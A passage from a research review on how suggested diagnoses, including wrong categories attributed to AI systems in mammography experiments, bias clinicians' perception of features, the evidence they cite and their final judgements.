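| The student's own | 50% | 10% |
| None | 44% | 9% |

Students given one suggested diagnosis listed significantly more of the visible signs than students who proposed their own diagnoses or had none, but not significantly more than students given five. They did not list significantly more features in total, so the suggestion seems to have directed them towards the signs of one disease without making them report more of everything. The students who proposed their own diagnoses are the better comparison because they had also read the case history, while the students with no diagnosis had not.

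When students thought of the correct disease themselves, they listed 60% of its visible signs, compared with 40% when they didn't. This difference doesn't establish that having the right idea helped them find the signs, because noticing more signs would also have helped them think of the disease, and students were not randomly assigned to think of it.

LeBlanc then named six features for each photograph and asked students to rate how likely each was to be present, from 1 to 5. The differences between the groups almost disappeared. Visible signs averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 in every group, so students apparently accepted many signs they hadn't listed once they were named. LeBlanc's explanation is that a suggested diagnosis directs attention to particular signs, and that naming a sign does the same for everyone. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman note in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists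 to Bias Medical Diagnosis* that practising clinicians also leave out features they later agree are present.

This result seems to conflict with the bronchiolitis study, where every radiologist answered a checklist of named features and the history still changed the answers. The images probably explain the difference. LeBlanc's expert had judged the signs in the photographs to be visible, so students mainly had to notice them. The radiologists also had to decide whether the streaks they saw were abnormal, and a checklist can draw attention to a streak without helping a reader interpret it.

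The 1996 experiment can't show what happens when a suggestion is wrong, because all its suggestions were correct. LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman returned to the interpretation of signs in *Believing is seeing* (2002). *Limiting the playing field* (LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues, 2004), a later ECG study, states that an incorrect suggestion was enough to make students interpret features incorrectly.

### Changing the diagnosis but keeping the features

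LeBlanc's doctoral research gives little support to the idea that clinicians who learn a suggestion was unreliable will look at the image again and see it differently. She varied how credible the suggested diagnosis was, followed it with a second suggestion, or reduced the number of diagnoses that participants had to choose from. These changes had a large effect on the diagnoses participants reached but only a small effect on the features they reported. Simply giving participants a suggestion, however, had a substantial effect on the features.

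LeBlanc and colleagues tested the shorter list of options in their ECG study. They taught ten ECG diagnoses to students who knew nothing about ECGs. The students then saw new tracings, each with a suggested diagnosis that was either correct or plausible but wrong, and reported all the features they could find. Some students knew only that a tracing could show any of the ten diagnoses. Others also got a list of three diagnoses and knew that one of them was correct.

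The suggestion strongly influenced which features students identified, and shortening the list to three options did not reduce its influence. The researchers had hoped that students would look for signs of each option and so depend less on the suggestion, but naming the alternatives evidently didn't make them do this. One diagnosis still stood out because the researchers had suggested it for that tracing. In the 1996 experiment, where five diagnoses had equal standing, students did list somewhat fewer signs of the correct disease than students given a single suggestion, though the difference could have been due to chance.

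A diagnosis can reasonably change while the features stay the same. Suppose a student who sees the woman with the red face considers only lupus and Cushing's disease. A senior doctor has suggested lupus, and the student takes this as making lupus four times as likely as Cushing's. The features on the student's list favour lupus by a further 1.5 to 1, giving combined odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. The student then learns that the senior doctor had confused the woman with another patient. Without the suggestion, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, even though the list has not changed. (All these figures are invented.)

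This correction is adequate only if the list was a fair record of the photograph. If the suggestion led the student to write "butterfly rash" instead of "red cheeks", part of the 1.5 to 1 came from the senior doctor. If, without the suggestion, the student would have listed features that favoured neither disease, the probability of lupus should be 50%. The student's estimate of 60% is then ten points too high because of a suggestion they believe they have discarded.

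When LeBlanc suggested a second, competing diagnosis, participants did not reinterpret what they had seen. She concludes that clinicians who have seen the evidence one way are "unlikely to see and label it differently". Participants may also have been reluctant to revise their answers, since a person can privately doubt a feature and still leave it on the list. Researchers could test this by comparing participants who receive the second suggestion after reporting their features with participants who receive it after only looking at the image.

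Either way, the explanation can mislead someone who reads it later. A clinician may reject the wrong diagnosis and give the right one, but still list features under names chosen to fit the wrong diagnosis.

### How a diagnosis could change the perception of a feature

In the 1996 thesis, LeBlanc used McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading, which Norman and colleagues had also borrowed, to explain how having a disease in mind could affect how someone perceives its signs. The model, called *interactive activation*, is a network of nodes arranged in levels for the strokes that make up letters, for letters and for words. Evidence from the page activates strokes, which activate the letters that contain them, which activate words. An active word, such as "trip", also sends activation back down to its letters. Incompatible nodes, such as two different letters in the same position, inhibit each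 other.

LeBlanc replaced letters with clinical signs and words with diseases. A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the network could produce both of her effects:

activation of a sign = evidence in the image + support from the diagnosis − inhibition from rival signs

In a hypothetical model, a student reports a sign when its activation reaches 1, and a suggested diagnosis adds 0.4 to the activation of each of its signs.

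- The woman's full face provides evidence of 0.8. Without a suggestion the student doesn't report it. If someone suggests Cushing's disease, it reaches 1.2 and the student does.
- Thinning skin, another sign of Cushing's, isn't visible in the photograph and provides evidence of only 0.1. The suggestion raises it to 0.5, so the student still doesn't report it.
- The red cheeks provide evidence of 0.8 for a rash and 0.8 for flushing. A suggestion of lupus raises "rash" to 1.2. The active rash then inhibits "flushing", say by 0.3, which leaves it at 0.5. If someone had suggested Cushing's first, the result would have been the reverse.

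The calculation agrees with the 1996 results, in which a suggestion made students list more of the visible signs but not more of the absent ones. Those results count against the simpler theory that a suggestion makes people willing to report any sign of the disease. That willingness, which psychologists call a *response bias*, should have increased reports of absent signs too.

The model can also explain why a suggestion's credibility has so little effect on the features. If doubts about the source cut the support from 0.4 to 0.2, the full face and the rash both still reach 1. A weak suggestion has the same effect as a strong one if it still raises the sign above the threshold.

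The network explains the second suggestion less well. If the student has already settled on "rash" and someone suggests Cushing's, "flushing" receives 0.4 of support but loses 0.3 through inhibition from the rash, so it stays at 0.9 and the student doesn't reinterpret the cheeks. This works only while lupus continues to support the rash. Once the student gives up lupus, the rash should fall back to 0.8 and stop inhibiting flushing, which should then replace it. In LeBlanc's experiments, the diagnosis changed a good deal but the features did not change with it. To account for this, the network would need an addition such as a memory for the name the student first gave the sign.

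Attention may better explain why students mention some signs and omit others. A student thinking of lupus looks at the skin and so never considers the shape of the face. But attention alone doesn't explain why two students who both look at the same red cheeks would call them different things.

### Unmistakable features on imaginary animals

In the interactive account, a suggestion only makes a difference to signs that are too ambiguous to reach the threshold without help. Hannah and Brooks removed the ambiguity to see whether the bias would remain. They taught university students to recognise four species of imaginary animal from line drawings. For example, a "ramus" has a five-sided torso, a spotted tail and four legs, and a "prin" has a cone-shaped torso, a curly tail and two legs. As in medical teaching, the researchers named and explained the features, using stories about how each one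 helped the animal to survive. By the end of training, the students identified more than 90% of the training animals correctly.

Each of the 24 test animals had two features of one species and one feature of another. Hannah and Brooks counted the species with two features as correct. Before showing an animal, the experimenter asked a question such as "How likely is it that number ten is a ramus?" The suggested species was correct for half of the animals, and for the other half it was the species with only one feature. The students rated the likelihood and then named the animal, with up to 30 seconds for each animal.

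The researchers also varied how familiar the odd feature looked. For some students it was an exact copy of a feature from training, so a prin might have the same legs they had learned on the ramus. For others, the researchers slanted the copy by 20 degrees, so it still showed four legs, but not ones the students had seen before.

After the test, the students described how they had decided. Some listed features that go with each species. Others described a rule for counting features, such as choosing the species with the most features present. The table shows for how many of the 12 animals they chose the species that had only one feature in its favour.

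| Strategy | Look of the odd feature | Wrong species suggested | Correct species suggested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Exact copy | 4.09 | 2.48 | 13.5 points |
| Listing | Slanted | 2.52 | 1.86 | 5.6 points |
| Counting | Both kinds | 1.02 | 0.62 | 3.3 points |

The suggestion biased students even though nobody could mistake four legs for two. Students who listed features were much more biased when they recognised the legs, while those who counted features showed little bias whatever the legs looked like. Hannah and Brooks sorted the students by strategy only afterwards, so the counters may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful. But that would not explain why familiar-looking legs increased the bias among students who listed features.

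Hannah and Brooks explain this by distinguishing a feature's description from its appearance. "Four legs" describes many animals, but the ramus's legs have a particular look that the students had seen only on ramuses. Hannah and Brooks argue that suggesting a species makes its features easier to recognise, and that many people treat the features they recognise most easily as the most important. The same could happen with a rash. A doctor who has seen many patients with lupus remembers how particular rashes looked, and may give a rash that closely resembles them more weight than the description "red facial rash" would justify.

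In this account, the suggestion can mislead someone who has identified every feature correctly, because it changes how much weight they give each one. In the interactive model, the suggestion acts earlier, when the person decides whether a feature is there. The two mechanisms could easily operate together. Hannah and Brooks themselves think ambiguous features may help explain why the medical studies found larger effects.

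Their other experiment provides evidence about attention. They divided the species into two groups, one with its important features on the upper half of the body and the other with them on the lower half. A wrong suggestion had a larger effect when the competing species were from different groups (22.5 percentage points) than when they were from the same group (about 12), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps students who expected a species with a distinctive tail looked at the lower half and neglected the head. In later work, Hannah removed the stories about survival and found a similar pattern, so the positions of the features seem to have been enough to produce it.

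Each drawing always came with the same suggestion and was compared with a closely matched drawing, so the design was not fully crossed. Hannah and Brooks checked the drawings on people who received no suggestions. In the experiment with two groups of species, any difference between the matched drawings mostly worked against the bias, so the 22.5 points may underestimate it.

A greater limitation for the study of explanations is that the students never listed what they saw on the test animals. Hannah and Brooks measured decisions and inferred the role of recognition from the pattern of errors. In *Featuring familiarity* (2009), they came closer to observing it. Eighty students named an animal, described the features that pointed to the correct species, and then named it again. They received no suggestions, and only a familiar-looking feature pointed to the wrong species. Students who relied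 on abstract descriptions and had initially followed that feature mostly changed their answers after describing the other features, which suggests that they had overlooked them. Those who relied on the appearance of features mostly kept their answers, even though they had just described the contrary evidence aloud or in writing.

Young (2009), in *The Role of Familiarity of Context and Features*, extended the idea to written cases. She taught beginners simplified psychiatric diagnoses, then gave them cases that supported two diagnoses equally well. They were more likely to mention a symptom in support of a diagnosis if the symptom's wording resembled a case from their training. The same happened when only irrelevant details about the patient, such as age or profession, were familiar. Familiarity can therefore affect the reasons people give as well as the categories they choose, at least when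 they have just learned the rules.

### Obvious signs that experts miss

Experts can miss obvious signs in a patient's appearance, even though they have seen far more patients than students have. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, showed medical students and experts head-and-shoulder photographs, three quarters of them from textbooks. Each photograph contained a clearly visible key feature of the patient's problem, but both groups often failed to notice it. Both groups became about 20% more accurate in their diagnoses when the researchers described the features in words.

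A correct suggestion made both groups report more of the key features. Brooks and colleagues attribute this to greater sensitivity to features that were really there, not to a general willingness to report more. In LeBlanc's master's thesis, which is probably an earlier account of the same research, even experts in general internal medicine who knew the diagnosis reported only 102 of 162 features (63%), compared with 83 (51%) for those who didn't.

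The experts who knew the diagnosis also seemed more likely to write "periorbital edema" where others wrote "puffy eyes", and to add features that fitted the disease but weren't in the picture. Both observations come from an informal reading of the answers, and the added features are hard to reconcile with the claim that only sensitivity had changed. LeBlanc found no such difference in wording among her students, perhaps because her questionnaire gave them the technical terms.

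The missed features may not have been obvious. Another group of physicians had rated them as unambiguous, but Hannah and Brooks point out that these physicians may have known or guessed the diagnosis, which can make a sign look obvious. If so, the raters might have been under the same influence that the researchers were trying to measure, and the experts' failures would be more excusable than they appear.

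The experts in these photograph studies received correct suggestions, which mostly helped them. The participants who reported features to fit a wrong suggestion were students and residents in the 2001 study and complete beginners in the ECG study, and LeBlanc and colleagues describe the influence on features as a finding about medical trainees. In the bronchiolitis study, however, experienced radiologists reported different features when given a false history, so experience is unlikely to give full protection against a wrong diagnosis. The shift of 20 to 70 percentage points in the 2001 study measures how trainees' diagnoses changed, so it should not be used to estimate the effect on specialists or on the features they report.

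## What doctors cite for and against a suggested diagnosis

In the photograph and ECG studies, people listed the signs they saw but didn't have to say which supported the suggested diagnosis and which counted against it. To test whether a wrong diagnosis changes how experts argue, researchers could give them images labelled with a diagnosis, sometimes a wrong one, and ask them to defend or dispute it. Nobody seems to have done this on a useful scale. A few small studies come close, but most of the evidence about doctors' arguments comes from written cases.

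### Experts asked to explain a label on an image

The closest match is the small ultrasound study by Smith and colleagues. The team flipped labels to see more clearly how experts extract features and build explanations, not to measure the effect of a wrong label. One doctor contradicted a wrong label by describing the movement he saw, but it would take a much larger study to find out how often experts do this.

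*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) tested something similar with an AI system that made real mistakes. Eight participants decided whether to certify the system's diagnoses of pneumothorax and justified their decisions. They certified correct diagnoses more often than incorrect ones, and example images made no reliable difference. Six of the eight had to say whether they agreed with the AI before justifying their decision, so they may have been defending a position they had just taken. The researchers analysed the justifications only descriptively. The system's mistakes also belonged to particular images, so the study didn't compare correct and incorrect diagnoses of the same image.

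A much larger set of explanations comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, for which 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and ordinary moles. They knew the biopsy-confirmed diagnosis and explained it by choosing features from a fixed list and marking regions of the image. Because every label was right, their annotations can't show how they would have explained an ordinary mole wrongly labelled "melanoma".

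### What residents would tell a supervisor

Features are harder to misidentify in a written case than in an image. If the text says that the patient has swollen ankles, a reader may overlook or ignore this, but is unlikely to mistake the swelling for something else. Differences between doctors' accounts of a written case therefore mostly reflect which features they choose to mention and how they weigh them.

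In an experiment that van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2011) presented at a conference, 38 internal medicine residents read four written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned correct suggestions to two cases and wrong ones to the other two. The residents accepted or rejected each suggestion, then listed the features they would mention when discussing the patient with a supervisor.

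On average, residents reported 39% of the features that supported the suggested diagnosis and 25% of those that supported the alternative. This gap was large compared with the variation between residents (t(37) = 4.40, d = 1.06). It appeared whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and whether or not the resident had accepted it. If a case contained equal numbers of both kinds of feature, the supervisor would hear roughly three that supported the suggestion for every two that supported the alternative. A supervisor who took the list as a fair summary would overestimate the support for the suggestion.

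The residents' decisions were poor. They averaged 1.13 on the two cases with right suggestions and 0.63 on the two with wrong ones. If each correct decision earned one point, they accepted about 57% of the right suggestions and 68% of the wrong ones. Van den Berge and colleagues conclude that residents had more trouble rejecting wrong suggestions than accepting right ones. But residents who couldn't tell the two apart, and accepted about 60% of suggestions regardless, would have had similar scores.

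The researchers also report that residents who accepted a wrong suggestion listed more features in its favour than residents who rejected it, which they suggest may indicate confirmation bias. The statistical support for this difference is weak. They give t(49) = 1.88 and p < 0.05, but the result is significant at that level only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives p of about 0.07. A one-sided test can be reasonable when researchers predict the direction of a difference in advance, but the prediction van den Berge and colleagues describe was that residents would favour the suggested diagnosis, and it didn't concern the difference between those who accepted it and those who rejected it.

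The 49 degrees of freedom are also puzzling, because 38 residents would give fewer if each were counted once. Some residents must have been counted more than once, and an ordinary t-test would treat their answers as if they came from different people. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that accepting the suggestion changed the list, because a resident who noticed more evidence for a diagnosis would have better reason to accept it.

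### Relevance or bias

One innocent explanation for the main result is that doctors mention features relevant to the question, as people do in ordinary conversation. Suppose a resident is discussing the breathless seventy-year-old woman whose referrer suspected pneumonia. The supervisor will want to know about pneumonia, so the resident mentions the patient's cough and raised temperature, even if the conclusion is "but I think it's her heart".

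Radiologists are similarly selective when they write reports. They usually document the findings that matter in the immediate clinical context and tend to leave out those that are borderline or need no action, according to work by Olatunji and colleagues cited in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models in Clinical Radiology Practice*.

Relevance explains why residents who rejected a suggested diagnosis could still list more features in its favour, even though those features would not justify their decision. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because doctors who dispute a diagnosis normally give reasons against it, and signs of the alternative disease are the obvious ones. Rejecting a suggestion should therefore shift the list towards the alternative, but van den Berge and colleagues describe the reporting as independent of the decision.

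Asking for counter-evidence would help to show whether residents leave out signs of heart failure because they want to be relevant or because they are biased. After hearing a resident's account, the supervisor could ask for everything that counts against pneumonia. A resident who had noticed the signs but thought them irrelevant should now mention them, and across many residents the 25% should rise towards 39%. If residents still left out the swollen ankles, the wish to be relevant could no longer explain the omission.

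Residents who don't cite swollen ankles as evidence against pneumonia might have forgotten them or failed to see that they counted against it. Asking residents at the end to pick out the case's features from a list that also includes features not in the case would help distinguish these explanations. A resident who recognises "swollen ankles" but didn't cite them as counter-evidence has probably misjudged their importance.

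Researchers could also vary what the listener knows, by telling half the residents that the supervisor has read the referral and the other half that the supervisor knows nothing about the patient. If residents are trying to be relevant, the suggested diagnosis should affect their lists mainly when the supervisor knows about it. If the suggestion changed how they read the case, both groups' lists should favour it.

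Van den Berge and colleagues did none of this, so their 39% and 25% measure what residents choose to report and can't be used to estimate how much they overlooked. LeBlanc's students accepted many signs in photographs once she had named them, which shows that what people report and what they overlook can differ greatly.

### New evidence and the leading diagnosis

Doctors could also give a one-sided explanation because they interpret each new piece of evidence as favouring the diagnosis they already think most likely. Psychologists call this *predecisional information distortion* because it happens before they decide on a diagnosis.

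The effect can make a doctor far too confident without any new evidence. In an invented example, the first facts about a patient favour heart failure over chronic lung disease by four to one, a probability of 80%. The doctor then learns four facts that fit both diseases equally well. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 80%. If the doctor in effect counts the first impression again with each new fact, and so reads each one as favouring heart failure by 1.5 to 1, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

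Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*, measured distortion in 102 physicians. Each physician read three patient scenarios that began with information favouring one of two diagnoses (the "steer"). The physicians then read neutral facts, rated how far each one favoured either diagnosis, and updated their overall judgement. Another 36 physicians rated the same facts in random order, outside the scenarios, so they had no leading diagnosis to defend. Their average rating served as the baseline.

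If positive ratings favour diagnosis A and negative ratings favour B, the measure is:

distortion = (physician's rating − baseline rating) × L

L is +1 if the physician's leading diagnosis is A and −1 if it is B. Suppose A is heart failure, B is lung disease, and a fact has a baseline rating of +1. A physician who favours heart failure and rates the fact +3 has a distortion of 2, as does one who favours lung disease and rates it −1, because each rating is 2 points from the baseline towards the favoured diagnosis. The baseline matters because a supposedly neutral fact may slightly favour one diagnosis.

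Kostopoulou and colleagues found significant distortion, which increased with the strength of the physician's belief in the leading diagnosis. Distortion averaged 1.04 among physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the less experienced. The third scenario ended with facts that opposed the steered diagnosis. Of the physicians who initially leaned towards that diagnosis, 56% still favoured it at the end, and those who distorted more were more likely to do so.

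A rating doesn't explain a physician's reasoning, and the physician might misunderstand the scale. For example, a physician asked how strongly a fact favours heart failure could instead rate how likely heart failure now seems. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, therefore had 50 family physicians think aloud by telephone while working through two cases, one of breathlessness and one of fatigue. Each case began with information favouring one of two diagnoses, chosen at random. The neutral facts that followed supported both diagnoses equally.

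Half the physicians used a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other, while the rest rated each fact separately for each diagnosis. The researchers classified what the physicians said about each fact. The table omits remarks that were unclear and facts that the physician didn't relate to the diagnosis.

| Remark about the new fact | Single scale | Separate scales |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the leading diagnosis | 64% | 68% |
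| Doesn't support the leading diagnosis | 3% | 14% |
| Supports the other diagnosis | 54% | 55% |
| Doesn't support the other diagnosis | 7% | 26% |

The ratings largely matched the remarks. In the group with separate scales, physicians who rated a fact as more favourable to the leading diagnosis than the baseline said that it supported that diagnosis 78% of the time, compared with 50% for other facts. When they rated a fact as less favourable to the rival than the baseline, they said it didn't support the rival 38% of the time, compared with 9% otherwise. So it is unlikely that distortion comes entirely from confusion about the scale. (The people classifying the remarks knew which diagnosis was leading, but not usually the ratings.)

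The table is also relevant to the innocent explanation of the residents' lists. Physicians made far more negative remarks when they had to consider each diagnosis separately, and the number rose for both diagnoses. A doctor may therefore say nothing against a diagnosis because of how the question was asked. But with either kind of scale, physicians made roughly twice as many negative remarks about the rival as about the leading diagnosis. Asking about each diagnosis separately made them more critical but did not clearly make them more even-handed, though 50 physicians are too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

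More criticism didn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Every fact gave both diagnoses some support, so remarks that a fact didn't support one of them were often mistaken. The wording could have encouraged these remarks, because the separate scales started at "no support". Displays that ask clinicians for evidence on both sides will have the same problem if their wording prompts objections that the case doesn't justify.

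Distortion matters most when it leads to a wrong diagnosis. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, gave 148 family physicians one of two cases in which they couldn't safely rule out a rare, serious disease. The physicians read a brief description, chose between that disease and a common, harmless one, then uncovered as many further facts as they wanted. Those who started with the harmless diagnosis tended to end with it. In a statistical analysis, this link was explained by their distorted ratings of the facts in between, and they hadn't looked at fewer facts than the others. Of the physicians who settled on the harmless diagnosis, 70% didn't refer the patient to a specialist, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one.

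That analysis can't prove that distortion caused the errors, because the researchers didn't assign the first diagnosis or the distortion at random. A physician with good reason to think such patients usually have the harmless disease might choose it first, rate the evidence accordingly and choose it again.

In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney), 84 family physicians gathered information freely about a patient whose features pointed partly to the heart and partly to muscles or bones. Forty-seven of them (56%) gave only the musculoskeletal diagnosis, although a heart condition could have been fatal. Nurek and Kostopoulou report that these physicians also strengthened the case for their preferred diagnosis and weakened the case for its rival, even though they hadn't rated each fact as they went along.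 This distortion therefore probably doesn't come only from making people rate every fact.

These physicians took their leading diagnosis from the patient's history or their own judgement, not from a label they were given. A diagnosis that someone else suggests may influence physicians less.

### Suggestions that change little

In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tested suggestions directly, but they gave family physicians long lists of possible diagnoses, while most studies give a single label. They hoped a list would make the physicians doubt their first idea, look for more information and judge it more evenly.

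In the first experiment, 194 physicians gave an initial diagnosis for each of two patients and then saw further, ambiguous information. For one patient, they also saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it, and the list didn't significantly reduce their certainty.

In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven further facts about each patient and rated how strongly each fact supported their own initial diagnosis. They rated the facts as slightly more supportive when they had a list of 12 suggested diagnoses (5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.5 without the list). The difference was significant, but the researchers had predicted lower ratings with the list. The list always came with the second patient, so practice or tiredness could have contributed.

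Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that physicians were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. For the third experiment, they recruited new physicians and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. These physicians changed their minds 18.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for those who had seen the full list. The difference fits the suspicion, but physicians without any list had changed their minds 18.0% of the time, and the new list made no significant difference to how physicians rated the facts. The evidence that a list reassures people is therefore suggestive at best.

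The physicians' initial certainty had a much clearer effect. In the second experiment, each extra point of certainty on a ten-point scale was associated with support ratings about half a point higher. More certain physicians also requested fewer facts and changed their diagnosis less often. Kourtidis and colleagues call these physicians' higher ratings biased, but some of the facts did favour one diagnosis over another. Physicians who suspected irritable bowel syndrome gave the facts an average support rating of 7.3, while those who suspected bowel cancer gave the same facts 3.2. One of the facts was the absence of blood in the stool, which fits irritable bowel syndrome better.

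Kourtidis and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from earlier consultations with actors playing patients. Physicians who received no suggested diagnoses mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, while those given a list of suggestions also recorded other observations as they explored other diagnoses. These physicians could ask whatever they liked, unlike the participants in the online experiments, so a list may have more effect when it can change the questions a doctor asks.

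Doctors also don't seem to become more trusting after a run of right suggestions, at least over a few cases. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 38 residents judged eight written cases, with 75 seconds for each. Half saw four right suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the reverse. The order made no significant difference, though the residents who started with right suggestions rejected slightly more of the wrong ones, an average of 2.53 out of four compared with 2.16.

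These averages imply that residents accepted about 41% of the wrong suggestions, although van den Berge and colleagues give 52% in their discussion. *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) reports a result close to the higher figure: 24 residents accepted about 53% of wrong suggestions and 74% of right ones. Both experiments recorded only whether the residents agreed. In the eight-case experiment, the wrong suggestions always came with the same four cases. Those cases were unlikely to be harder than the rest, because 15 other participants had diagnosed them without suggestions and got 82% right.

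A wrong suggestion can leave accuracy unchanged. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six invented referral letters: two with a right diagnosis, two with a wrong one and two with none. The suggestions rotated across the cases. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, accuracy averaged 0.57 with right suggestions, 0.51 with wrong ones and 0.46 with none. The differences in accuracy, confidence and time spent weren't significant.

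One patient had heart failure, and the wrong suggestion was pneumonia. All 12 interns who saw this case without a suggestion got it right, as did 10 of the 11 whose letter named pneumonia. A case of ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary) was much harder. Only 2 of 12 interns recognised it without a suggestion and 2 of 15 when the letter named appendicitis, but 6 of 12 did when the letter named torsion. A wrong suggestion can do little harm when the diagnosis is obvious or when almost everyone would miss it anyway. These groups are very small, though, and even the study as a whole could have missed a drop in accuracy of several percentage points.

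Staal and colleagues suggest that interns reason more deliberately than experienced doctors and so notice when a case contradicts the suggested diagnosis. That is hard to reconcile with the ECG study, in which suggestions strongly influenced complete beginners. The form of the evidence may explain more of the difference. The letters described the patient's signs, while the ECG students had to identify the signs in a tracing and could also be misled at that step. Results from written cases may therefore underestimate how much a wrong suggestion affects the way doctors explain an image.

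AI advice can lower performance on written cases too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose version had none. The main outcome was a composite score for diagnostic reasoning, so it doesn't separate the reasons physicians gave from the diagnoses they reached.

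Interns listed fewer alternative diagnoses when Staal and colleagues' letters suggested a diagnosis. They listed an average of 1.85 alternatives when the letter named no diagnosis, 1.52 when it named the right one and 1.42 when it named a wrong one. They may have considered fewer possibilities. But an intern who diagnoses heart failure may also see no need to list "pneumonia" as an alternative when the letter already mentions it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the missing alternatives were mostly the diagnoses named in the letters or ones that nobody had mentioned.

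## Mammograms shown with a wrong AI category

Radiologists describe and grade breast images with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which has standard terms for features such as the shape of a lump and whether its edge is smooth, blurred or spiculated (drawn out into fine spikes). The radiologist then assigns a category based on how suspicious the image looks. Category 1 means nothing to report, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless one that needs another look within months, 4 a suspicious one that usually calls for a biopsy, and 5 one that is very likely to be cancer. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) points out that the category helps determine what happens to the patient next, although it isn't a diagnosis.

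A radiologist should describe the features of a mammogram first, then assign a category, then recommend a plan. An AI system that displays "BI-RADS 4" before the radiologist has read the mammogram reverses the first two steps, so the radiologist starts with a conclusion and looks for features that support or contradict it. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of the danger in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A radiologist worries about subtle spiculations on a lesion but disregards them because an AI tool has given the lesion a low malignancy score. The radiologist reports the lesion as probably benign, and a biopsy later finds an invasive cancer.

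In this story the radiologist saw the feature and discounted it, which the final category would not show. Experiments with AI categories have mostly recorded only the final category.

### How often radiologists follow a wrong category

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that later studies often use for comparison. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a BI-RADS category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists' average experience of reading mammograms, included in the table, comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

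| Group | Radiologists | Mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | About 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists trusted the system far more than themselves. Their median scores out of ten were nine for its accuracy and two for their own skill.

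As in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, nobody read the images without advice, so the 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The help was probably large, because radiologists with five months' experience scored almost as well as those with eleven years' when the suggestion was right. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of their unaided level. Without AI, residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience chose the same category as experts 46.6% of the time. If Dratsch and colleagues' beginners had the same unaided score, right suggestions added 33 points and wrong ones took away 27. The two studies used different images, so this split is only an illustration. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions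 may also have been harder than the other 28, which would explain some of the gap.

The AI was fake, and the researchers chose its mistakes. A real system tends to make mistakes on ambiguous images, but researchers can attach a wrong category to a mammogram that most radiologists would have read correctly. The experiment therefore measures how willing radiologists are to follow a category better than it measures the harm a particular product would do.

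The overall damage also depends on how often the system is wrong. If e is its error rate,

share correct = (1 − e) × (accuracy with right suggestions) + e × (accuracy with wrong suggestions)

If the AI were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% right overall. If it were wrong on 5%, they would get about 77%, assuming they trusted both systems equally. They would probably trust the more accurate system more and follow its rare mistakes more readily, whereas 12 errors in 40 gave alert radiologists several chances to become suspicious.

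Dratsch and colleagues measured the radiologists' ratings, bias, confidence and opinion of the AI, but not which features the radiologists saw. A BI-RADS category should follow from a description of the image, but a radiologist who copied the AI's suggestion would choose the same category as one who saw something suspicious. The result is still a reason to worry about explanations in practice, because a radiologist who accepts the AI's category must also write a description to go with it.

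In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, with at least a month between sessions. The radiologists read first without AI, then with categories from a working AI system, and finally with the categories and heatmaps, which are coloured overlays marking the areas that most influenced the system. The researchers moved 30% of the categories by one step without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the study in detail.

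When the AI's category appeared before the radiologists gave a rating, they followed it in 36.1% of the readings where it was wrong (65 of 180). When it appeared afterwards, they gave up a correct first rating for the wrong category in 33.9% of such readings (61 of 180). Committing to a rating first seems to have given little protection. The researchers call the first effect automation bias and the second anchoring, although "anchoring" fits poorly because these radiologists abandoned their first impressions.

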